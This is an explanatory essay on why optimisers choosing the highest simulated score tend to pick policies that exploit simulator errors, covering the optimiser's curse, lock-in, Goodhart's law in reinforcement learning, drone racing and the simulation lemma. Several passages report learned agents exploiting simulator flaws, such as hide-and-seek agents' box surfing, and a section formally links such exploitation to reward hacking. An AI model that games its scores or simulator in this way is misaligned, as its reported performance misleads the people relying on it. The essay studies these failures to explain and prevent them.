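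The proof assumes the real robot is another draw from the same distribution as the training domains. The bias therefore measures overfitting to the sampled domains, not error from a mechanism missing from all of them. Suppose every copy of a simulator leaves out battery sag, as most simulators do. Drawing friction and mass a million times would bring the bias close to zero, but policies that accelerate hard would still score too high, by the same amount in every copy.

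### Errors that repeat every time

So far the errors have mostly been random, like the rolls of a die, but a simulator's errors usually repeat. The same policy in the same physics engine gets the same unwarranted push from the floor every time. The optimiser's curse can still apply to errors like these.

Bastani and colleagues show that picking the best simulated score can pick simulator error, using an example with no randomness. The real outcome depends on one setting, t, between 0 and 1. It rises in a straight line to its highest value at a turning point, then drops steeply to zero at t = 1. An analyst has unlimited data, spread evenly over all settings, and fits a straight line through the origin. The line keeps rising, so the optimiser picks t = 1. If the turning point is at 0.99 and the highest real outcome is 10, the line explains about 96 per cent of the variation and predicts 9.95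 at t = 1, where the real outcome is 0. The optimiser has picked a setting in the one small region where the model is badly wrong, at the end of the permitted range. Refitting the line to fresh data would give the same answer.

A straight line is an obviously poor model for a curve with a peak, so in the other example the analyst's model could be exactly right. Refugees might settle in one of two places, A or B. Their chances of finding work depend on a personal characteristic x and not on the place, but nearly everyone in the data went to B, so the data can't show whether x matters everywhere or only at B. Ridge regression, a common fitting method, penalises large coefficients, so it splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. The fitted model therefore implies that people with low x would do better at A, and the optimiser sends them there for an imaginary gain. The model is accurate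 on people like those in the data, and retraining it on a new sample produces almost the same mistake.

Bastani and colleagues then simulated the matching of refugees with American locations in more realistic detail, and made sure that no assignment policy could beat random placement. They tested a standard method, which fits a model, chooses placements with it and then uses a model to score them. The estimated employment gains were about 60 per cent. Studies of the real problem had used similar methods and estimated gains of 22 to 75 per cent. The real gains weren't necessarily zero, but the method would have produced a large estimate either way. One of the teams behind those studies has since begun estimating the gains without relying on a model, and Bastani and colleagues call the preliminary results promising. Bastani and colleagues also found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science*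 that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 relied on a model to measure the improvement, and 35 used the same model to optimise the decision and measure the improvement.

Testing a policy in a second simulator therefore offers little protection if engineers built it from the same assumptions as the first.

An error that all the candidates share does not affect the choice, and partly shared errors affect it less than independent ones. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of ρ, the part that differs between candidates has a standard deviation of σe√(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the disappointment in the three-policy example above halves, from 0.85 to 0.42. Errors in a real simulator are more likely to be shared within a family of policies than across all of them. If the simulated floor gives every bounding gait too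 much push, bounding gaits score too high relative to walking gaits, and comparing more bounding gaits will not reveal the error.

### Edges that the simulator underrates

The argument so far doesn't require errors at the edges to be favourable on average, and they might well be unfavourable. Badly simulated contact can throw a robot across the room, which usually ruins its score, and the hide-and-seek game's designers penalised leaving the playing area. An optimiser avoids a region where every candidate scores badly.

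A region that the simulator underrates on average can still supply most of the top scores. Suppose the simulator underrates the hundred edge candidates in the example by 3 points on average, with the same spread as before. They then make up only 16 per cent of the candidates scoring above 3, but still about 76 per cent of those scoring above 5. A harder search weakens the protection from average pessimism because it selects the few candidates with large favourable errors. Pessimism protects fully only if it covers those candidates too.

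### Optimisers that climb instead of sampling

The worked example treats the search as a lottery in which the optimiser draws candidates at random and keeps the best. Evolution is a little like that, but gradient ascent is not. Each of its steps, of size η, depends only on the slope of S at the current policy:

x ← x + η(∇R + ∇e),

where ∇R and ∇e are the slopes of the real score and the error. A huge favourable error somewhere far away has no influence on this step. If the path to it leads through policies that score badly, gradient ascent may never get there, and the premise that the search reaches the edges fails.

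A smooth error that grows towards an edge is enough to lead an optimiser there. Let x be how hard a robot pushes off the ground, with a real score of R = 4x − x² and a simulator error of e = x²/2, which is tiny for gentle pushes. The simulated score is their sum, S = 4x − x²/2, and the optimiser climbs from x = 0 to its maximum at x = 4. The real score rises from 0 to 4 as x goes from 0 to 2. It then falls back to 0 as x goes from 2 to 4, while the simulated score rises from 6 to 8. The climb involves no randomness, so every run from the same start would end at the same place.

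More generally, at any smooth peak of S the slopes of R and e cancel, so ∇R = −∇e. Unless the error is flat there, the real robot would do better with a slightly different policy, in the direction in which the favourable error shrinks. The distance to the best real policy depends on the shapes of both curves, and may often be small.

Reinforcement learning falls between climbing and sampling, because it adjusts a policy step by step but also tries random variations in many simulated copies at once. Longer training gives it more chances to find a distant exploit, such as the box surfing that the hide-and-seek agents found. A policy with more adjustable parameters also has more directions in which an error can rise. Bastani and colleagues similarly expect the curse to grow as a model takes in more features, because bias can arise in more places.

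### Good policies that never get a trial

Simulator errors can also make the optimiser discard good policies, which is harder to notice. Engineers eventually run an overrated policy on the real robot and discover the error, but nobody runs the discarded policies, so the errors that underrated them stay in the simulator. In the worked example, an edge candidate with a real score of 3 is better than nearly every other candidate. It still has about a one in six chance of a simulated score below zero, compared with about one in a thousand for an interior candidate with the same real score.

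Updating the simulator with data from the real system may not correct the mistake. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg et al., 2026) gives the example of a shop that uses a simulator to decide how much stock to order. The shop keeps placing its usual order and sells out each time, so it can't tell whether a larger order would have sold too. If the simulator estimates the result of each action separately, its estimate for an action nobody tries never changes. Parikh and colleagues call this lock-in.

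They prove that the resulting loss can grow with the square of time. In their example a simulator was accurate when its makers calibrated it, and correctly preferred one action to another. The neglected action then improves by a fixed amount D in every period in which the operator takes the usual one, and after T₀ periods the two are equally good. The operator sees no change in the results of the usual action, so never switches. Over a horizon that ends at period T, the operator falls behind the best fixed plan by at least

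D((T + 1 − T₀)/2)² − D/4.

With D = 1 and a hundred periods left after the two actions become equal, the loss is about 2,500. The best plan would switch halfway through those periods, when the neglected action is 50 points better, and keep that advantage for the remaining 50 periods. The example is contrived, since an action rarely improves just because people avoid it. It also assumes a simulator that was once right and became wrong as reality changed. But an operator whose simulator undervalued an action from the start could keep avoiding it for the same reason.

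The solution is to try some actions that the simulator does not recommend, though this lowers returns when the simulator was right. Parikh and colleagues show that this loss is unavoidable if a change in the real system affects only untried actions. Suppose an operator wants at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change. If nothing has changed, the expected loss is then at least three-quarters of the smallest loss that one such trial can cause. In their simulated fleet of vending machines, extra data improved on the original policy's value by at most a few per cent when unsold stock was cheap. Planned trials usually did best when unsold stock was expensive and demand had shifted at many machines.

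Lock-in is weaker in a simulator whose predictions share parameters. A robot that only walks slowly still provides data on friction and joint stiffness, and correcting a physics engine's values for these also changes its predictions for running. Parikh and colleagues prove a version of this for shops and vending machines: if demand can take only a few known forms, sales at the usual order sizes may be enough to work out what a larger order would earn. But data from slow walking can't reveal a mechanism that has no effect until the robot runs.

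## Why good solutions often lie at physical and design limits

Even with a perfect simulator, an optimiser would often end up at an edge. The fastest lap of a racetrack uses all the grip the tyres have, and the lightest bridge for a given load has no steel to spare. This does no harm if the simulator is perfect, but engineers have usually tested a real simulator least near the machine's limits, so the search can lead to solutions whose simulated scores nobody has checked. This problem is separate from selection for error, since it can arise even if errors play no part in choosing the winner.

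### Why a linear score is highest at a corner

A score is linear if each extra unit of a variable always adds the same amount. Suppose the allowed choices form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents, such as a triangle or a cube, in any number of dimensions. Then at least one corner, or vertex, has the highest score. To see why, write any point x of the polytope as a weighted average of its corners v₁, …, vₖ:

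x = w₁v₁ + … + wₖvₖ,

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. Because the score is linear,

S(x) = w₁S(v₁) + … + wₖS(vₖ).

An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so some corner scores at least as well as x. If the best corners tie, the points between them score equally well. In n dimensions a corner lies on at least n of the flat sides, so the best design with twenty variables can sit at twenty limits at once.

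### Reinforcement learning as a choice of visit frequencies

The return of a policy is not usually linear in the policy's own parameters, but it is linear in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define this visit frequency, for a finite number of states s and actions a, as

η(s, a) = P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γP(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ²P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …

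A policy's visit frequency η(s, a) is the sum over all time steps t of γᵗ times the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, where γ is the discount factor. The expected return is the sum of η(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, where r is the reward. The visit frequencies of all possible policies form a convex polytope, and each corner belongs to a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Finding the best policy therefore means maximising a linear function over this polytope. Such a function always reaches its maximum at a corner, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same polytope with the frequencies rescaled to add up to 1.

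A corner of this polytope need not be a physical extreme, since a policy that always coasts is just as deterministic as one that always uses full throttle. But a deterministic policy concentrates its visits on fewer situations. It takes only one action in each state it reaches, where a random policy would try every action, and it may never reach most states. Its real score then depends on how accurate the simulator is in those few situations.

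Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to explain Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, suppose a robot crosses a carpet and then some tiles on every run, taking either long or short strides on each. Let x be the share of runs with long strides on the carpet and y the share with long strides on the tiles. The possible policies fill a square. In the simulator, long strides save two seconds on the carpet and one on the tiles, so the average time saved per run is S = 2x + y. On the real tiles, long strides make the robot slip and lose a second, so the real average is R = 2x − y.

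An optimiser that starts in the middle of the square and climbs S as steeply as it can moves in a straight line from (½, ½) to (1, ¾), and the real score rises from 0.5 to 1.25. At the side of the square, x can't increase any further, so the optimiser moves along the side instead. Raising y to 1 lifts the simulated score from 2.75 to 3 but lowers the real score to 1.

Karwowski and colleagues show that if the two scores' directions differ by less than 90 degrees, the real score always rises along the first stretch through the interior. It can start to fall once the path bends along a boundary. The simulated score also climbs more slowly after each bend, and they argue that this makes a fall more likely the longer the search continues. They tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated pairs of true and mistaken rewards. The real score rose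 and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. Because the rewards were random and the environments were so simple, we can't infer from this how often it happens to robots.

Their account also assumes that the simulator gets the motion right and only the rewards are wrong. If the simulator gets the motion wrong, the same policy visits different states in reality, so its real score is no longer a linear function on the simulator's polytope. The best simulated policy still sits at a corner, but the real score may not rise and fall as they describe.

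In the example, the best real policy takes long strides on the carpet and short ones on the tiles. This policy is also at a corner of the square, so searching for a corner was correct, but the optimiser chose the wrong one.

### Variables missing from the objective

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described another reason optimisers reach extremes in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If an objective depends on only some of a system's variables, he wrote, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". A variable missing from the objective can still affect the variables in it. If using more of it helps and carries no penalty, nothing stops the optimiser before it reaches a limit. The lens that grew to 20 metres thick is an example, since the requirements did not mention thickness. Similarly, if neither the score nor the simulator includes the temperature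 of a robot's motors, nothing steers the optimiser away from solutions that overheat them.

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* says that Russell's remark is not obviously true. It accepts that extremes are likely when a system maximises or minimises something and so pushes it to unusual values, but suggests they may not be when a variable only has to take some plausible value. A robot that has to walk at an ordinary pace may not need to overheat anything. An optimiser also has no reason to push a missing variable to an extreme if that variable has no effect on the score, such as the colour of the robot's paint. So Russell's "often" seems right for resources that an optimiser can trade for a higher score, but doubtful for everything else.

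### A cart that has to stop

A cart has to travel d = 10 m in a straight line and stop, in the shortest possible time. It can accelerate or brake at any rate up to a limit a. When it has gone x metres, its speed can be at most √(2ax), because it started from rest, and at most √(2a(d − x)), because otherwise it could not stop in time. The trip is quickest if the cart always goes as fast as both limits allow, so it should accelerate fully for the first 5 m and brake fully for the last 5 m. This takes 2√(d/a), or about 4.5 seconds if a is 2 m/s².

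Now suppose that the real brakes are 20 per cent weaker than the simulated ones. Halfway along, the square of the cart's speed is 10a, so the cart needs

10a / (2 × 0.8a) = 6.25 m

to stop, and overshoots by 1.25 m. If there were a wall at the 10 m mark, the cart would hit it at 2 m/s. The controller could notice halfway through that the cart was slowing too gently, but it would already be braking as hard as it could.

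A plan that uses only half the limit takes about 41 per cent longer (√2 times as long), but it needs braking of only 0.5a. The weak brakes can still supply 0.8a, so the cart stops on the mark.

That is more caution than the problem requires. If the engineer had known how strong the brakes were, the best plan would have been to start braking after 4.44 m, and the trip would have taken only 6 per cent longer than the simulated one. That plan still accelerates and brakes as hard as the cart can. The best plan therefore lies at the cart's limits, as it did in the simulation, but the simulator overestimated how hard the cart could brake.

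### Aerofoils tuned to a few conditions

In 1987 the aerodynamicist Mark Drela designed an aerofoil, the cross-section of a wing, for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (Drela, 1998), he tried to improve it with an optimiser that could add dozens of small waves to its surface to minimise drag at one fixed amount of lift.

With no other constraints, the aerofoil soon became too thin to build, so Drela fixed its thickness at two points and the angles of its front and rear edges. The optimiser also tended to increase the wing's nose-down twisting force. This did not count towards drag but would have required a heavier structure, so Drela fixed it too. Thickness and twisting force both behaved as Russell's remark would predict.

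The constrained search cut drag by 13 per cent at the chosen lift. But as Drela gave the optimiser more freedom over the shape, the range of lift over which the improvement held shrank to almost nothing. At most other settings the new aerofoil was worse than the original. On a slow wing like this one, the air separates from the surface, forms a small bubble and then reattaches, which causes drag. The optimiser had added a bump that filled the bubble. When the lift changes, the bubble moves and the bump no longer fills it.

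When Drela scored the design at two amounts of lift, he got two bumps. Scoring it at six amounts gave six bumps, although the penalty between those amounts was much smaller. A second aerofoil, for flight near the speed of sound, behaved similarly. Optimising it at a single speed cut drag by 37 per cent at that speed but increased drag at lower speeds. Optimising it at four speeds produced what looked like a worthwhile improvement. Drela concluded that the number of test conditions has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of shape variables.

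Drela used the same flow simulation throughout. The bumps came from the choice of conditions to simulate, so more accurate physics would not have removed them. Each bump was just high enough to catch the separated air, so the bumps were not a case of a variable running to its limit either. They are closer to the overfitting of a policy trained on a few sampled floors.

Aerofoil optimisation still most commonly means minimising drag at a single design point, and the resulting shapes can perform poorly away from that point, according to *Comparison of Point Design and Range-Based Objectives for Transonic Aerofoil Optimization* (Poole, Allen and Rendall, 2018).

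### Racing drones near their limits

Drone racing rewards flying at the drone's physical limits, and learned policies have become very good at it. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) reports that Swift, a racing system from the University of Zurich and Intel, won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions. Judging by average thrust and power on the fastest laps, Swift flew closer to the limits of its motors than the human pilots did. The races took place on a real track, so this part of the advantage Swift had in simulation carried over to physical flight.

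Swift needed a corrected simulator to do this. The team first trained a policy in simulation and flew it for three runs, about 50 seconds in total, while external cameras recorded the drone's true position. They measured how far its real accelerations differed from the simulated ones, and how far off its own estimates of position and speed were. They added both kinds of error to the simulator and trained the policy further. Repeating the procedure changed lap times by only about 0.02 seconds.

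Kaufmann and colleagues also compared Swift in simulation with a controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. This controller had the best lap time when the physics was idealised and it knew its exact position. It couldn't complete a single lap once the team made the aerodynamics more realistic or added errors to the position estimates. The failure resembles that of the cart with weak brakes, but flying at the limit may explain only part of it, because two learned policies that had no real flight data failed the same tests, and one of them had trained with domain randomisation.

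In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won a race in Abu Dhabi against other autonomous drones and three human world champions. It reached 100 km/h with a single camera and no outside help. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes several policies trained for the event, which clearly traded speed against reliability. The most reliable policy took about 23 seconds over two laps and completed 88 per cent of 43 flights, while one that took about 17 seconds completed five of seven.

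Both crashes of the 17-second policy happened because hard manoeuvres and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its maximum of 16 g. Its readings became badly wrong, and the drone lost track of its position. The team then replaced the accelerometer's readings with predictions from the drone's mathematical model whenever the two differed too much. With this change the policy completed all three of its remaining flights, compared with two of four before.

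The simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates less well, because it did not accurately model errors in the drone's camera-based estimates of its position. After collecting data at higher speeds, the team had also added drag that grows with the square of speed and propeller thrust that changes with the airflow. Bahnam and colleagues note that these effects matter more as policies become more aggressive, so a simulator that is accurate enough for one policy may not be accurate enough for a faster one. On the fastest lap, the measured forces sometimes differed from even the improved model by more than 30 per cent, but the policy, which had trained with large random variations in the physics, still completed the lap.

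A limit can also change during a flight. As a drone's battery drains, the top speed of its motors falls. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy that estimates the current top motor speed as it flies and adjusts its path to match. The drone reached 21 m/s and accelerations of 6 g.

Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* that a policy that can't adapt needs a safety margin. Their drone started with a cautious policy and a simple model, and corrected the model from its own flight data. In about 100 seconds of flying, its top speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s, and its commands came close to the largest its controller allowed.

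### Telling a good edge solution from a falsely good one

An edge solution can be good but uncertain, like the cart's plan, or it can look good only because of a simulator error, like the bounding gait that got an unrealistic push from the floor. One way to tell them apart is to correct the simulator and run the search again. The optimiser would still choose full braking after the brakes were corrected, but would no longer choose the bounding gait after the floor was corrected.

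Both effects can occur in the same solution. In the earlier example with 900 interior and 100 edge candidates, suppose the edge candidates' real scores average 2 points higher than the interior candidates', because good designs tend to lie near a limit, and everything else stays the same. The winner now has an expected simulated score of about 9.9 and an expected real score of about 2.8. That is better than the 2.3 the engineer would expect from searching only the interior, so searching the edge was worthwhile. But the winner's simulated score is still about 7 points too high.

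Real advantages near the limits also make an optimiser more likely to select solutions because of the simulator's errors, since these advantages can lead the search to the edges even if the errors are small along the way.

### When the best solution is not at a limit

Many scores peak inside the allowed range. A strictly concave score curves downwards everywhere, so each further increase in a variable helps less and may eventually hurt. The real score for the earlier robot that pushed off the ground, 4x − x², is strictly concave and peaks at x = 2. If the machine allows any x up to 5, the best choice is far from the limit, but if the limit is 1.5, the best choice is the limit itself.

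Engineers can create such a peak by charging for effort. Suppose the cart's objective is to minimise the trip time T plus c times the total squared acceleration over the trip. For a given T, the cheapest plan reduces the acceleration steadily from 6d/T² at the start to −6d/T² at the end, and the total squared acceleration is 12d²/T³. Minimising

T + 12cd²/T³

gives T² = 6d√c, so the acceleration never exceeds 1/√c. With c = 1 and a limit of 2 m/s², the cart uses at most half its limit and takes about 7.7 seconds. Brakes that are 20 per cent weaker make no difference to it.

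Whether a penalty on acceleration keeps the cart away from its limits depends on the penalty's form. If the penalty is proportional to acceleration instead of its square, the total depends only on the cart's top speed. The quickest way to make the trip at a given top speed is to accelerate fully, coast and then brake fully, so the cart still reaches its limits on both acceleration and braking. A small penalty may also be too weak to prevent this kind of behaviour. Swift's reward included a term for smooth commands, and SkyDreamer's included a penalty for fast rotation, yet both drones flew very aggressively.

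Many reinforcement learning algorithms similarly add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's actions are. The best policy then gives every action some probability, which keeps it away from the corners of the visit-frequency polytope. As the bonus shrinks, the best policy moves back towards a corner.

Good solutions often lie at limits when working the machine harder keeps improving the score by more than any penalty for the effort. This is common when engineers want the shortest time, the lowest weight or the largest load. It is less common when a robot has to walk at a set speed, save energy or handle something gently, because extra effort soon makes the result worse.

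## Why a high simulated score can hide a bad policy

An overrated policy can still be the best one available, as in the earlier example where good designs tended to lie near a limit. The case for worrying about high simulated scores needs several steps:

1. Choosing the highest simulated score tends to select a policy that the simulator overrates.
2. Each action leads to the next state, so small errors at each step can add up to a large error in the score.
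3. With errors that large, the simulator may rank a worse policy above a better one.
4. Engineers who test the winner in the same simulator get the same errors again and do not notice.
5. They then run the policy on a physical machine, where it may use the motors' full force.

Any of these can fail. Selection, for instance, inflates scores very little when the candidates differ by much more than the simulator's errors.

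### How small errors compound

A simulator computes a run one step at a time, starting each step from the result of the last. Asadi, Kim and colleagues wrote in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) that, in learned simulators, errors in predicting one step "can get magnified" when the model runs on its own predictions.

Suppose each prediction is off by at most ε, and the system multiplies any existing difference between two states by at most L per step. After H steps the predicted state is off by at most

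ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹).

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an estimate of the same form. With an error of 1 mm per step, the total error after 50 steps is at most about 1 cm if L is 0.9, 5 cm if L is 1, and 1.16 m if L is 1.1. The first case is like a bowl, where marbles released from slightly different places come to rest together, and the last is like the top of a ball, where they roll apart.

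The policy also affects L. A robot with locked joints topples further after any small push, but one that moves its feet to recover ends up in nearly the same state even from slightly different starting points. Errors therefore compound least when the policy keeps correcting itself in a stable task, and most over long runs in which a small difference decides whether the robot falls.

### The simulation lemma

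The simulation lemma converts an error per step into a limit on the error in the score. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) states its assumptions. The simulator and reality have the same states, actions and discount factor γ, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The same policy runs in both. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, so no score can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which also serves as the effective length of the task in steps.

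The last assumption limits the simulator's error at each step. For every state and action, the total-variation distance between the simulated and real probability distributions over the next state is at most δ. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. If δ is 0.001, the probability that the robot is on the floor after a step can differ by at most 0.1 percentage points between the simulator and reality.

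If the rewards themselves are correct, the classical lemma gives

|S − R| ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)².

If the simulator also gets rewards wrong by up to ε_R, the limit grows by ε_R/(1 − γ). The main term arises because each step can send a share δ of the probability to the wrong state. Landing in the wrong state can lower the return by at most γ/(1 − γ), the most a run can still earn from the next step onwards. There are effectively 1/(1 − γ) such steps.

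Lobel and Parr found that this counts some errors twice. It lets the simulator misplace a fresh 0.001 of the probability at every step, so after 2,000 steps it has misplaced twice as much as exists. They instead tracked the share of probability on which simulator and reality still agree, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. This leads to a smaller limit:

|S − R| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

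The table compares the two limits for δ = 0.001.

| Discount factor | Highest possible score | Classical limit on the error | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 499.7 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99,990 | 9,091 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a simulator this accurate can be wrong about a policy's score by about a tenth of the highest possible score. With a discount factor of 0.999, the classical limit on the error is 999 when the highest possible score is 1,000, so it rules out almost no error. Lobel and Parr's limit is tighter but still allows an error of half the highest possible score.

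No general formula can improve on the bound in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), because the paper constructs a case that reaches it exactly. In robot terms, suppose a robot earns a point for every step it stays upright. The simulated robot never falls, but the real one has a one in a thousand chance of falling at each step and can't get up again. With a discount factor of 0.999, the simulated score is 1,000 and the real score is about 500. The paper concludes that better guarantees will have to come from training simulators differently, not from sharper analysis.

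Both formulas describe the worst case, in which every error lowers the score as much as possible and the robot never recovers. If the robot in the example could get up within 100 steps, its real score would be about 913 instead of 500.

The lemma compares one policy's scores in two worlds, whereas an engineer wants to know how much worse the chosen policy is than the best one. Let x* be the best policy in reality and x̂ the one with the highest simulated score. Since S(x*) is at most S(x̂),

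R(x*) − R(x̂) ≤ [R(x*) − S(x*)] + [S(x̂) − R(x̂)].

Each bracket is at most the limit in the table, so the loss from the choice can be up to twice that limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, that is about 18 points out of 100.

### Why the lemma rarely describes a real simulator

A physics engine usually predicts a single next state. If that prediction is off by a hundredth of a millimetre, the engine has given no probability to the state that really occurs, and the total-variation distance is 1, the maximum. An excellent simulator can therefore have the same total-variation distance as a useless one.

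In theory, learned simulators accumulate error no faster than other reinforcement learning methods, but in practice they have a reputation for doing much worse. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, suspects the reason is a mismatch between the theory and how the simulators are trained. The theory assumes a small total-variation error, while engineers usually train world models to make a single prediction close to the recorded one. A small training error of that kind does not guarantee a small total-variation error.

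They can be enough if the score is smooth, meaning that nearby states lead to similar future scores. Suppose the future score in the simulator changes by at most K points for each metre of difference between two states. Then

|S − R| ≤ γK/(1 − γ) × (average distance between predicted and real next state).

With K = 10, a discount factor of 0.99 and an average error of 1 mm, the score is off by at most about 1 point. Contact often breaks this condition. A robot that stands when its foot lands 1 mm short of the edge of a stair may fall if the foot lands 1 mm beyond it.

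The average in Jiang's formula covers only the states that the policy visits in reality, so a simulator can be very inaccurate in other states without affecting the error in that policy's score. This helps a cautious policy that stays where engineers recorded their data, but not one that moves towards the edges.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, measured how much such limits overstate the error. They derived a limit for smooth systems without randomness, which holds only if γL(1 + P) < 1, where L is again the most by which the system can amplify a difference and P is the equivalent for the policy. What happens otherwise is an open question. The limit held in all 525 artificial problems they tried, but the typical error was about 29 times smaller than the limit in one group of problems and about 286 times smaller in the other. In a few problems the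 error came within a fraction of a per cent of the limit, so engineers can't simply divide the limit by 29.

Compounding errors affect learned simulators in practice. In *DRILL*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a simulated robot arm inside a world model that predicts video. When they lengthened the imagined runs from 20 steps to 200, the success rate of an existing method fell from 67.4 to 49.8 per cent. They measured success in a physics simulator, not on a robot, so the figures reflect how far the world model drifted from that simulator. Their own method, which trains the world model to produce better policies instead of more accurate pictures, did best at 100 steps and still reached 78.6 per cent at 200.

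Engineers can also train a world model to be less sensitive to its own errors. Most world models learn to predict one step ahead from recorded states, but then run on their own predicted states, which differ slightly. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fed the model its own predictions during training. Policies trained in this model succeeded in 71.2 per cent of trials on a set of long simulated tasks, compared with 61.4 per cent for policies trained in a model that had learned to predict only one step ahead. The method also improved a policy's success rate on a physical robot, though with only 20 trials per task.

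### When the simulator ranks the worse policy higher

A large error in a score does not always change which policy is chosen. If the simulator is never wrong by more than B points, it can rank two policies in the wrong order only if their real scores differ by less than 2B. With the 9-point limit from the table, a policy that earns 80 points in reality will always outrank one that earns 60 but could rank below one that earns 75.

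In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues make such reversals their definition of exploitation. They compare two transition models, which are rules giving the probability of each next state, and keep the reward the same. The two models are exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains policies x and y such that

R(x) > R(y) and S(y) > S(x).

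Their main theorem is that when the set of policies is large, the simulator and reality almost always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. It requires that neither the simulator nor reality gives every policy the same score, and that the two do not rank all policies identically. Under these conditions, if engineers can adjust each action's probability slightly in every direction, a simulator that treats some policies as equal when reality separates them must also put at least two policies in the wrong order.

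The proof compares the direction of change that raises S fastest at each policy with the direction that raises R fastest. If the directions differ, some small change raises S while lowering R, and the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If they coincide everywhere, the two models rank all policies identically. Limiting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not remove the reversed pairs.

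Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, given a true reward and a finite list of policies, there is nearly always a different reward that merges some policies into ties, or separates some tied ones, without reversing the order of any two. A finite list is therefore safer for reward functions, but Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that this guarantee does not carry over to transition models.

The counterexample amounts to a game with two rooms and two buttons, where one button scores a point in the first room and the other scores a point in the second. The player is equally likely to start in either room. One policy always presses the scoring button, another always presses the other one, and a third presses the same button everywhere. However the buttons move the player between rooms, the first policy gets the maximum score, the second gets zero and the third gets something in between. Every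 simulator therefore ranks the three policies in the same order as reality, so none can have the milder fault, which contradicts the guarantee.

This is hardly bad news for an engineer, since every simulator of the game ranks the three policies correctly. More generally, a simulator will correctly rank a finite list of policies with no ties if its errors are smaller than half the smallest gap between real scores. Bhamidipaty and colleagues do not determine which finite lists allow a simulator to differ from reality without reversing the order of any two policies.

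### How exploitation relates to reward hacking

Reward hacking is formally defined in a similar way, as two reward functions ranking two policies in opposite orders in the same environment. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that exploitation implies reward hacking, in that whenever a wrong transition model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward function would have reversed the same two in the real environment. They construct this function by rewarding situations that the worse policy visits more often and penalising those that the better one visits more often.

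A mistaken reward can misrank policies in ways that no mistake about where actions lead could. Suppose the true reward counts presses of a left button and the mistaken reward counts presses of a right one. The two rewards rank "always left" and "always right" in opposite orders. A mistake about where the buttons lead could not reverse the ranking, because such a mistake would not change how often each policy presses each button.

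### A horizon within which large reversals are impossible

Since small reversals are nearly unavoidable, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also ask when large ones can occur. They call two models ε-exploitable if reality prefers one policy by more than ε points while the simulator prefers the other by more than ε. Using Lobel and Parr's limit, they prove that this is impossible if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than

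H = ½[1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)],

where δ is again the largest total-variation error per step and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

With δ = 0.001 and a tolerance of ε = 1 point, H is about 32.6 steps, or roughly two-thirds of a second for a robot that chooses an action 50 times a second. Within that horizon, the policy with the highest simulated score scores at most 2 points less in reality than the best policy. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), which is 31.6 steps here. Under that rule, a tenfold longer horizon requires a simulator a hundred times as accurate.

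The formula is exact for the worst possible pair of models, but ordinary pairs can behave much better. Bhamidipaty and colleagues searched random models of a three-state problem with a 10-step horizon for pairs that ranked some policies in opposite orders. In one pair, the largest reversal was 0.66 points, while the theorem allowed up to 8.79. In another, it was 4.35 out of a possible 8.52. They also blurred a model by mixing its probabilities with pure chance. The blurred model was wrong by up to 0.14 per step but still ranked all the policies they compared in the correct order.

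Even if a reversed pair exists, an optimiser may not find it, and the loss may be small if it does. The two policies in the proof can be almost identical, with scores that differ by a millionth of a point. They can also both be mediocre, so that no optimiser would choose either, while the same policy scores best in both the simulator and reality. And if every policy in a set is within one point of the best real score, a reversal within that set can lower the chosen policy's real score by at most one point. The theorem also covers only finite numbers of states and actions, whereas a robot's joints move continuously.

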